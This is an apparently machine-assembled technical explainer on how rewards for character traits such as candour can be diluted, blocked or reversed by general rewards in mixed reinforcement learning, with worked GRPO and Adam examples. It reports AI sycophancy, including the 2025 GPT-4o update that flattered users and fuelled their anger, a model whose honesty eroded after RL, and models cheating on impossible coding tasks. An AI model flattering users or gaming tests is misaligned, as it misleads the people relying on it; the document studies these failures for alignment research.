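# Interference between character training and general helpfulness in mixed reinforcement learning

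## Training a character trait and general helpfulness in one run

Character training gives a language model lasting traits, such as honesty, warmth or a habit of disagreeing when it should. It happens in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Post-training also makes the model useful by teaching it to follow instructions, do arithmetic correctly and write answers that people like. Several developers now pursue both aims with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mixed RL trains one model on several objectives in the same run.

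Training a character trait and general helpfulness in one run can make the training for each less effective. Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish the pitch for a food van, and the loan repayments in the plan come to more than the van is likely to earn. A candid assistant points out the flaw. A developer can train this habit with a character objective, which is a reward, with its prompts, for instilling one lasting trait. The run will also contain general objectives, which are rewards for broad usefulness, such as correctness, instruction following or user preference. A user-preference reward may favour praise, because users often like to hear that their pitch is great, and a run full of maths problems may contain very few prompts that call for candour. In either case, the model may end up less candid than the same candour training would have made it on its own. This shortfall is called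 interference when the other objectives cause it.

### The public recipe for character training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer to describe the practice. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company drew up a list of traits. One of them, which is close to the food-van case, includes the words "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude wrote possible user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several answers to each with the traits in view, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then used the rankings to train a preference model, a second model that predicts which of two answers would rank higher. The training used no human ratings, though researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

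The first open implementation came seventeen months later, in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a constitution, here a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements that describe one persona. The researchers wrote constitutions for eleven personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a sycophantic one and a "flourishing" one that tells people hard truths.

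The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher answers each prompt in character, with the constitution added to the prompt, and the student answers the same prompt without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the student more likely to answer like the teacher and less likely to answer as it did before.

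The student then answers ten introspective prompts a thousand times each (one is to write a Wikipedia-style biography of itself) and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these 12,000 transcripts, hoping to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out.

They ran the recipe on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. To test whether it worked, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, then had a judge model identify the choice, collecting 25,000 judgements. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so quite different models had converged on similar personas. Scores on common benchmarks hardly changed.

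The recipe behind that last result uses no RL, so the result is not evidence that mixed RL avoids interference. Both training stages work from a fixed set of texts, and the three models had already been through general instruction training. No reward for correctness or user approval competed with the persona during training. Lambert (2025), who co-wrote the paper on the recipe, concluded in *Opening the black box of character training* that a character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is making data that match one's intentions. That may well be true of character training on its own. Public research has been slow to go further. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026) still suggests RL with checkable rewards as a possible later addition to character training.

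### What developers have said about character rewards in RL

Companies include character in RL but say little about how. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* calls the subject largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. As Lambert says in *An Introduction to Character Training*, the methods are the ordinary ones of post-training with a more precise target.

The clearest disclosure is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real traffic, and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for its predecessor, GPT-4o. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a broader use of large-scale RL to optimise the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other reasoning models as graders.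 Neither document gives the weights on the different rewards or a comparison run without the character reward. The fall in GPT-5's sycophancy is real, but these omissions make it hard to attribute to any one part of the training.

Anthropic gives even less detail about RL. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the document plays a "crucial role" in training, and Lambert recounts that the company confirmed using supervised training on an earlier version of it. At least one developer has stopped using mixed RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training separate specialists for different domains and replacing the mixed RL stage with distillation.

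### From a score to a changed model

How a reward for candour could lose out to another reward depends on how RL turns scores into changes in the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, outlines the process. Developers show the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and then make the higher-rated ones more likely. Methods that do this are called policy-gradient RL. The "policy" is the model, treated as the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

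The model first samples several responses to the food-van prompt, say four. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Suppose two of them mention the loan repayments and two don't.

A grader then scores the responses. For a maths problem, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For candour, the grader has to be a model, either one trained on preferences or a judge with written criteria. General objectives often use judges too. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a general RL stage in which a judge checks each response against a list of criteria, such as faithfulness to the prompt, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the response satisfies. In the food-van example, the candour judge gives 1 if the response names the flaw and 0 otherwise.

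A raw score is not yet much use, since 0.6 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. So the algorithm computes an advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work described here, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This calculation is called group normalisation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each candid reply gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1.

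If all four replies had flattered the user, all four advantages would be zero and the prompt would teach the model nothing about candour. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which uses GRPO against sycophancy, notes this problem in groups whose responses are all sycophantic or all correct, and screens its prompts to avoid them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also shrinks advantages most in the groups where rewards differ most, so *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), on teaching models new facts, uses a variant that omits this step.

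Last comes the update. For each response there is a direction in parameter space that raises its probability fastest, written $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The algorithm multiplies each direction by the response's advantage and averages over the $G$ responses in the group:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The result is an estimate of the gradient, the direction that increases the objective fastest. The optimizer moves the parameters a small step in that direction, which makes the candid replies slightly more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

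GRPO adds two restraints, both of which appear in the full objective in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). One is clipping. A batch of responses often serves for several small steps, and by the second step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. So for each token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm tracks a ratio $\rho$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

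$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, clipping means that raising the probability of a token in a candid reply by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. GRPO takes clipping from an older algorithm, PPO. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes GRPO as a PPO-style method without the separate network that PPO trains to estimate advantages.

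The other restraint is the KL penalty. It subtracts from the objective $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of RL. The penalty keeps the model fluent and preserves abilities that the rewards don't measure. It also holds back the trait, because a model that started out flattering people is penalized for stopping. This happens in a trait-only run too, a comparison run that trains the character objective without the general ones, so it does not by itself count as interference.

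### Two ways to mix the objectives

A developer can score each response on the trait and on general quality together. This is the form with several rewards on one response, and the usual way to carry it out is scalarisation, which turns the rewards into one number by a weighted sum:

$$R_i = w_{\text{trait}}\, r_{\text{trait},i} + w_{\text{gen}}\, r_{\text{gen},i}$$

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, a familiar case that doesn't involve character, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for correct formatting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the formatting weight as 0.1, small enough not to dominate. *Pressure, What Pressure?* is closer to candour. It scores each response separately for holding its position under pressure, following the evidence and avoiding empty agreement, and normalises the total.

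This table uses the food van example again, with invented scores. The preference score predicts how much users would like the reply and represents a general objective. The three right-hand columns give GRPO advantages when candour is the only reward, when the two rewards have equal weight, and when candour has a quarter of the weight of preference.

| Reply | Candour | Preference | Candour only | Equal weights | Candour at a quarter |
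|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw and stops | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | +0.37 | −1.12 |
| Praises the pitch | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.37 | +1.12 |
| Names the flaw and reworks the plan | 1 | 0.6 | +1.00 | +1.36 | +0.87 |
| Fixes the grammar, ignores the loan | 0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.36 | −0.87 |

With equal weights, the mixture reinforces the reply that is both candid and useful more than the one that is merely blunt. When the candour weight is 0.25, praise becomes the most strongly reinforced of the four replies, even though candour is still rewarded. The candid replies average 0.4 on preference and the other two average 0.7, so the candour weight must exceed 0.3 for this group to favour candid replies on balance.

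The alternative is to use separate prompts for each objective, with a trait reward on trait prompts and general rewards on general prompts, and to mix both kinds in each batch. In the food-van case, five prompts in every hundred might contain a flawed plan, with a reward that depends only on whether the model names the flaw. The other ninety-five would be maths problems, coding tasks and everyday requests with their own rewards. GRPO computes advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt, so it never compares a candid reply with a correct proof.

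The clearest example is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They built conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and paired each conversation with criteria for a good response. They then trained one model on 5% trait data and 95% standard RL data, and a baseline on standard data only, using the same compute. On held-out trait conversations, the mixed model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The mixed model did at least as well as the baseline on every capability and instruction-following test they report, but it refused slightly more everyday requests (2.7% against 1.5%).

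In a control run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same trait conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction following on them. That model showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. The gains therefore came from the trait reward, and prompts that merely give a model the chance to be candid are not enough. The experiment doesn't show how much the trait lost by sharing the run, because every RL run in the comparison kept at least 95% standard data and there was no trait-only run to compare against.

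Real pipelines often combine the two forms. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a second RL stage, after one for reasoning, that adds both new reward signals and new prompts to make a model more helpful and harmless.

### Why shared parameters matter

With separate prompt sets it may seem odd that a maths problem could affect candour at all. The reason is that there is only one set of parameters. If $g_{\text{trait}}$ and $g_{\text{gen}}$ are the gradients of the two objectives and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

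$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(w_{\text{trait}}\, g_{\text{trait}} + w_{\text{gen}}\, g_{\text{gen}}\big)$$

and the model that answers the next food-van prompt is the model after the whole step. The parameters that shape its tone with a would-be caterer also shape its tone with a student or a programmer. If a general reward teaches the model to be agreeable with the programmer, some of that agreeableness can reach the caterer.

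OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case of such leakage. It traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score replies higher when they contained creature words. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Shared parameters may not fully explain the spread, since OpenAI also found goblin-heavy text in the supervised training data of a later model. Leakage through shared parameters can also run the other way, with a general reward changing a personality.

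The effect can also be beneficial. When Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the 5% of training data that taught the trait to health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. In one evaluation, which used impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A trait spreads through shared parameters from the prompts that teach it to those that don't, so a developer who wants a lasting character cannot simply confine the trait to separate parameters.

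Researchers knew this problem long before chatbots from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Tasks can help each other by sharing internal features, but the shared network may do worse on some task than a network trained on that task alone, which is called negative transfer. Remedies include reweighting the tasks, giving each task some parameters of its own, and "gradient surgery", which alters conflicting gradients before the update. Mixed RL has the same problem and can use many of the same remedies, but the model generates its own training examples, whereas in ordinary supervised learning they stay fixed. If a preference reward makes candid replies rare, for example, the candour judge has fewer of them to reward.

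### Dilution, blocking and reversal

Interference can take three forms that call for different responses. In a made-up example, a run that trains only the trait raises the share of replies that name a flaw from 30% to 80% in 200 steps.

Dilution is interference in which the model still learns the trait, but more slowly, because the trait's share of the update is small. The mixed run also reaches 80%, but later. If candour prompts make up 5% of each batch, twenty batches of the mixed run contain as many of them as one batch of a trait-only run with the same batch size. Training for longer or increasing the share of candour prompts would fix this.

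Under blocking, the trait stops improving below the level it reaches when trained alone, however long training runs. For example, candour might climb to 55% and stay there, in which case more steps of the same mixture would waste money. But a mixed run at 55% after 200 steps could reflect either dilution or blocking.

Reversal means that the combined update weakens the trait, so that candour falls from 30% to 20% even though the run rewards it. The right-hand column of the food-van table is a small example, since the candid replies there have a negative total advantage. A run can also move between these conditions, gaining candour early and losing it later.

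They are harder to tell apart in a real pipeline than their definitions suggest. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that included a rule to be honest. They used synthetic documents, then supervised examples, then 60 steps of GRPO on constitution questions mixed with maths, code and chat prompts, with a judge model rewarding adherence to the constitution. The model's rate of lying on MASK, an honesty test, fell after the first two stages and rose almost to its starting level after the RL stage. The model still followed other rules, almost always choosing the cheeses and American companies that its constitution told it to prefer. The loss of honesty looks like reversal, but the general prompts may not have caused it. The judge could have been rewarding a kind of honesty that MASK does not measure, and the paper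 reports no RL run on the constitution questions alone, which would settle the question.

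## How one objective slows, stops or reverses another

For a small enough training step, whether a trait gets stronger or weaker depends on one inner product. Let $J_{\text{trait}}(\theta)$ be the average trait reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $g$ be the direction in which the optimizer moves. Then

$$J_{\text{trait}}(\theta+\eta g)-J_{\text{trait}}(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle g_{\text{trait}},\,g\rangle$$

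This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It treats the reward near $\theta$ as linear, and the inner product gives its slope along $g$. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used the same expansion in supervised training to predict which examples would most improve a model on a chosen task. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) applied it to single responses in RL on maths problems. Reinforcing one response changes the log-probability of another by roughly the step size times the advantage of the first response times the inner product of the two responses' gradients.

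In a mixed run that simply adds the objectives, $g = g_{\text{trait}} + g_{\text{gen}}$, so

$$\langle g_{\text{trait}},g\rangle=\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The first term is what the trait would gain if it were the only objective. The second is what the general objective adds or takes away.

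Suppose the trait gradient has length 1 and the general gradient has length 4. The table gives the change in each reward, in units of the step size.

| Cosine between the gradients | Trait reward | General reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +16.0 | +17.0 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | +15.2 | +15.4 |
| −0.25 | 0 | +15.0 | +15.0 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +14.8 | +14.6 |

A cosine of −0.3 is an angle of about 107 degrees, so the trait can weaken even when the gradients are far from opposite. The total reward rises quickly in all four rows, so a developer who plots only that total would think every run was healthy.

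With weights on the objectives, the trait stops improving when

$$\cos\varphi=-\frac{w_{\text{trait}}\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert}{w_{\text{gen}}\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert}$$

and it declines when the cosine is lower still. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived this condition for RL agents with several goals. Doubling the trait's weight in the example moves the threshold from −0.25 to −0.5. If the trait's weighted gradient is the longer of the two, the threshold is below −1 and no amount of conflict can stop the trait at first order.

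With separate prompt sets, each objective's share of the batch acts as its weight. If candour prompts make up 5% of the batch and the two average gradients are equally long, the trait stops improving when the cosine between the gradients falls to −5/95, or about −0.05, which is a very slight conflict. Jagadeesh and colleagues used this split and their traits still improved. Presumably their general data barely opposed the traits, or the trait gradients were much longer than the general ones, but they don't report either quantity.

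### Slower learning without any conflict

In the table's first row, the trait gains 1, the same as it would gain alone. Two gradients at right angles don't interfere with each other as long as the optimizer applies their sum unchanged. In practice, the optimizer usually limits or rescales the sum, which can slow training of the trait even when the gradients don't conflict.

The simplest case is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. (It is separate from GRPO's clipping of probability ratios.) If the trait gradient has length 1, the helpfulness gradient has length 4, and the cosine between them is 0, the combined gradient has length $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}\approx4.12$. With a limit of 1, the optimizer divides the whole gradient by 4.12, and the trait's gain falls from 1 to about 0.24. A trait-only run is not clipped, because its gradient is already within the limit.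 The mixed run therefore needs about four steps to match one step of the trait-only run, which is dilution. With a limit of 5, neither run would be clipped. Clipping never turns a gain into a loss, because it shortens the step without changing its direction.

Raising the learning rate fourfold would restore the speed at which the model learns the trait, but the general objective would also move four times as fast. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests this point in forecasting by training a model on three synthetic data sources of different scale, using a loss that grows with the scale. The model learns the largest-scale source first and the smallest last, even when the overall gradient is rescaled to the length it would have under a scale-free loss. Learning rate, clipping and adaptive rescaling all act on the size of the batch gradient, but the problem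 is how much each objective contributes to it.

### What Adam does to the trait's share

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer, which gives every parameter its own step size. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It then moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so large gradients don't cause enormous steps.

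However, all objectives share Adam's average of squared gradients. Take a single parameter whose trait gradient is always 1, and whose general gradient is +4 in half the batches and −4 in the other half. In a trait-only run, Adam divides the gradient by 1. In the mixed run, the gradient alternates between 5 and −3, so the squares average 17 and Adam divides by the square root, 4.12. The trait's contribution falls from 1 to 0.24, the same loss as under clipping, even though the general gradient averages zero.

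*AdaTask* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in a small network trained on two regression tasks, one with coefficients about ten times as large as the other's. The network was trained with RMSProp, which scales its steps as Adam does. In joint training, the learning rate was very close to what the large task would have had alone, and far too small for the other task. The large task accounted for more than 80% of the updates on almost every shared parameter.

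Adam can also protect a small objective. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) proved that if one task's loss is multiplied by a constant, Adam cancels the constant in parameters that only that task uses, but not in shared parameters. Their computer vision networks had a separate output module for each task, whereas a chat model has no separate module for a trait such as candour. Still, by the same reasoning, a trait should keep most of its learning speed in any parameters where the gradients from general helpfulness training are small.

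Because Adam changes the direction of the step as well as its length, the ordinary inner product no longer predicts the trait's gain. If $v_j$ is the average squared gradient of parameter $j$, and momentum is left aside, the change is

$$\Delta J_{\text{trait}}\;\approx\;\eta\sum_j\frac{g_{\text{trait},j}\;g_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

This sum can have the opposite sign to the plain inner product. *MAdam* (2026) proves that this reversal can happen only when training on several objectives. With one objective, every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum can't be negative. In a synthetic two-task problem, Adam's rescaling increased a loss that the combined gradient was meant to reduce.

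In the case with cosine −0.2, suppose the general gradient lies entirely in the second of two parameters, as (0, 4), and the trait gradient is (0.98, −0.2). The combined gradient is (0.98, 3.8), and its inner product with the trait gradient is 0.96 − 0.76, so the trait gains 0.2. If the first parameter has very noisy gradients, Adam might divide it by 8 and the second by only 4. The terms become 0.12 and −0.19, and the trait loses 0.07. If the first parameter were quiet and Adam divided it by 1, the trait would gain 0.77. The same pair of gradients can therefore help or harm the trait depending on noise unrelated to either objective's direction. For this reason, Xia and colleagues replaced each training example's plain gradient with its Adam update, including momentum, when they estimated the example's influence.

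### The same rule in terms of scores

Comparing a large model's gradients takes a lot of compute. When every response gets several rewards, one version of the rule uses only the scores. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this version the local covariance law.

Take one prompt. The model gives response $y$ with probability $p(y)$. Let $r(y)$ be its trait reward and $s(y)$ the score that training actually optimises, such as a weighted sum. Suppose an update raises the average score while a KL penalty keeps it close to the old model. The best new distribution is

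$$p^{+}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{\eta s}\right]}$$

where $\eta$ now sets how far the probabilities may move. For small $\eta$ this is close to $p(y)\,[1+\eta(s(y)-\bar s)]$, with $\bar s$ the average score. Responses that score above average become more likely in proportion to their lead. Multiplying by $r(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]\;\approx\;\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_p(r,s)$$

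The trait reward rises if responses with high total scores tend to show the trait. Over many prompts, the change depends on the covariance between total score and trait reward within each prompt, averaged across prompts.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts, $w_{\text{trait}}\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{trait}})+w_{\text{gen}}\operatorname{Cov}(r_{\text{trait}},r_{\text{gen}})$. This has the same form as the gradient rule, with standard deviations in place of lengths and a correlation in place of the cosine. In the table of four food-van replies, candour has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance with preference of −0.075. If preference has weight 1, the sum is positive only when the candour weight exceeds 0.075/0.25, or 0.3, which is the same threshold found earlier by comparing averages.

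Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has only two replies to choose from. They work in symbols, so the numbers here are invented. One reply is candid and earns 1 for candour and 0.4 for preference. The other is flattering and earns 0 and 0.9. With a candour weight of 0.1, the candid reply scores 0.5 in total and the flattering one 0.9. If the model starts out giving each half the time, the covariance between candour and the total score is

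$$0.5\times0.5\times(1-0)\times(0.5-0.9)=-0.1$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the law predicts that the share of candid replies will fall by 5 percentage points in one step. The exact formula gives a fall from 50% to 45%. The share is 12% after ten steps and 2% after twenty, even though the run rewarded candour at every step. The total reward rose throughout.

With two replies and fixed scores, the decline never reverses, because the covariance is the product of the two probabilities, which are positive, and two score differences, which are constant. With a third reply, the decline can reverse. Suppose the model at first mostly gives muddled answers, which miss the flaw, please nobody and have a total score of 0.1, and rarely produces polished flattery.

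| Step | Muddled (score 0.1) | Candid (0.5) | Flattering (0.9) | Covariance of candour with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | +0.077 |
| 6 | 26% | 50% | 24% | +0.004 |
| 10 | 10% | 44% | 46% | −0.063 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | −0.040 |

Training at first favours candid replies because most of the alternatives are muddled and score lower. Once muddled replies are rare, the main alternative is flattery, which scores higher, so training starts to reduce candour. The rewards and their weights are the same at step 0 and step 20, but the covariance changes sign because it depends on the responses the model produces, and those have changed. The average covariance across prompts can also change sign. The model may first master the prompts where the candour and preference rewards agree. Its responses to each of those prompts are then all alike, so those prompts stop contributing,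 and the average depends on the prompts where the two rewards disagree. Lu and Jiang suggest a similar shift for a maths run in which accuracy first rose and then fell. A developer who finds the candour weight adequate in the first few steps therefore has little evidence that it will be adequate at step 500.

The law also applies to GRPO, with qualifications. Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation can't change the sign of that prompt's covariance, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the average. Lu and Jiang also show that the guarantee still holds when the probability ratios are clipped, as long as clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

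A more serious limitation is that the derivation lets each response's probability change independently, whereas in a real network they all depend on the same parameters. This matters a great deal when each objective has its own prompts, because the score on a candour prompt is then just the candour reward, whose covariance with itself can't be negative. The covariance would therefore show no interference on the candour prompts even if training on the maths and chat prompts were eroding candour through the shared parameters. Detecting that erosion requires the gradient version of the rule.

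### Traits the model rarely shows

The two-reply formula contains the product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of candid replies. This product is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p=0.01$, so candour improves about 25 times more slowly for the same difference in score. This problem is called starvation, and it arises because RL can only reinforce what the model samples, so a trait that rarely appears is rarely reinforced.

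With small groups of responses, learning can almost stop when candid replies are rare. If a model is candid 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight contain at least one candid reply. At 1% the figure is 8%, and at 0.1% it is 0.8%. When candour is the only reward, all the responses in a group with no candid reply get the same score, so the group gives no signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the slowdown, since in a large group it turns the factor $p(1-p)$ into its square root, but a group with no candid reply still gives no signal.

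A rare trait can also become rarer during training. The probabilities of all replies to a prompt must add up to one, so whatever makes other replies more likely makes the candid one less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for different prompts, training on one prompt can also lower the probability of a good answer to another. A common trait recovers from these losses because the model keeps sampling it and being rewarded, but the model samples a rare trait too seldom for it to recover this way.

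Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in maths. They trained three small models with GRPO and tracked correct solutions that the original models had produced. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce those earlier solutions. They improved on problems where the correct answer had been likely at the start and got worse where it had been unlikely. On the Minerva benchmark, one 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 29%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67% to 61%.

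The Qwen models in their experiment solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, and during RL it replaced code almost everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had been more accurate. So a general manner of answering spread from prompts that rewarded it to prompts where it was less accurate. An agreeable manner learned from everyday chat could presumably replace candour in the same way, though nobody has shown this in a comparable experiment.

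The usual restraints did little to prevent this interference. Ratio clipping limited changes on the training batch, but changes on responses outside the batch increasingly exceeded the same limits. The usual form of the KL penalty is an average over the current model's responses, so it increases little when the model stops giving a rare kind of answer.

Comparing a mixed run with one that leaves out the other objectives gives evidence of whether those objectives are to blame. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *POPE*, again in maths. They chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained it on 256 of these either alone or together with 256 easier ones, which it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems brought faster gains on the hard set at first, but progress then levelled off below what training on the hard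 problems alone achieved. This fits the definition of blocking, at least over the length of the runs. When the added problems were easier still, with a success rate near 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

A smaller version of the experiment used only one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one far more than a closely related problem that was just as easy. Rewarding randomness in the model's word choices didn't restore learning on the hard problems. Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution did, because the model could then earn some reward.

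How much of this applies to character depends on how often the model already shows the trait. A modern chat model asked about a flawed business plan will probably mention the flaw some of the time, and a trait that appears in 30% of responses is common enough to be reinforced. Traits that are foreign to the model, or that general rewards have already made rare, are more likely to appear too seldom for that.

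### Ray interference

Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind described the underlying mechanism in 2019, before anyone used RL on chat models at scale, and named it ray interference. It occurs only when the objectives have conflicting gradients and the agent learns more slowly about an objective the worse it does on it.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for taking the action that matches the situation. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a third that both share. Raising the shared parameter makes the first action more likely in both situations, which helps in one and hurts in the other. The policy can learn to get both right, but the cosine between the gradients for the two situations is −0.5 at every point.

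If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates, each gradient's length is proportional to $J(1-J)$. Suppose the agent is right 10% of the time in the first situation and 50% in the second. The lengths are then in the ratio 0.09 to 0.25, so the first success rate falls if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.36. At a cosine of −0.5, it falls while the second rises. According to their equations, it drops to about 8% and starts to recover only when the second has passed 80%. Its gradient is so short by then that it recovers slowly, and the learning curve shows a long plateau followed by a second rise.

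Supervised learning on the same problem, with the same cosine between gradients, has no plateau. Its gradients are proportional to $1-J$, so the weaker skill has the larger gradient (0.9 against 0.5), and the conflict can't stop it from improving. Plateaus also disappeared when the agent chose its actions at random during training, or when each situation had its own parameters. With eight situations and eight actions, most runs learned the last few skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

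This makes dilution and blocking harder to tell apart. A trait stuck on such a plateau would look blocked for most of a run, but would come back if training continued until the general objective stopped changing the model. It is doubtful that this would happen in practice, because a user-preference reward has no obvious point at which the model has finished learning it. Schaul and colleagues caution that many deep RL systems show no plateaus, perhaps because common training tricks remove them.

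### Where first-order reasoning fails

The Taylor expansion ignores curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Lu and Jiang prove a bound that includes it. If $L$ limits how fast the trait's gradient can change, a step along $g$ improves the trait reward by at least

$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{trait}},g\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

In the earlier case with cosine −0.2, setting $L=1$ gives a guaranteed gain of $0.2\eta-7.7\eta^2$, which is positive only for step sizes below about 0.026. When the trait trains alone, the guaranteed gain is $\eta-0.5\eta^2$, which is positive for any step size below 2. These are worst-case bounds, so a larger step may do no harm. The penalty grows with the square of the general gradient's length, so a long general gradient can make a step too large for the trait even at a cosine of 0, where the first-order rule predicts no interference.

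Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict between gradients isn't harmful on its own, since the summed gradient is still the right direction for the summed objective. They attribute the harm to conflict combined with gradients of unequal length and high curvature. An update then helps the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients predict. In their two-dimensional example, Adam gets stuck in a steep valley where all three conditions hold. Their argument concerns only the summed objective, which can improve exactly as its gradient predicts while the model loses candour that the developer values for its own sake.

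Negative cosines between gradients are also weaker evidence of conflict between objectives than they seem. In their vision experiments, Elich and colleagues found no consistent evidence that gradients conflict more between tasks than between different images within one task. Tasks differed more clearly in the lengths of their gradients. A conflict between the candour and preference gradients in a single batch may therefore reflect ordinary variation between prompts. Estimates from a handful of candour prompts will be even noisier.

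Non-negative cosines between gradients don't guarantee that every objective will improve. In Lu and Jiang's maths runs, some objectives declined even though the measured cosines were mostly non-negative. Simply adding the gradients can't produce that decline at first order, so the cause was probably something the cosines don't capture, such as the optimizer's rescaling, curvature or sampling noise.

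Finally, the rule applies only to a single step from a given set of parameters. In the three-reply example, candour gained for six steps and then collapsed, and in the ray-interference example, a skill declined and then recovered fully. In both cases, predicting the end of the run from a measurement at the start would have given the wrong result.

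## Comparison runs that show whether a trait is being held back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, then published an account of what it thought had gone wrong.

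The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

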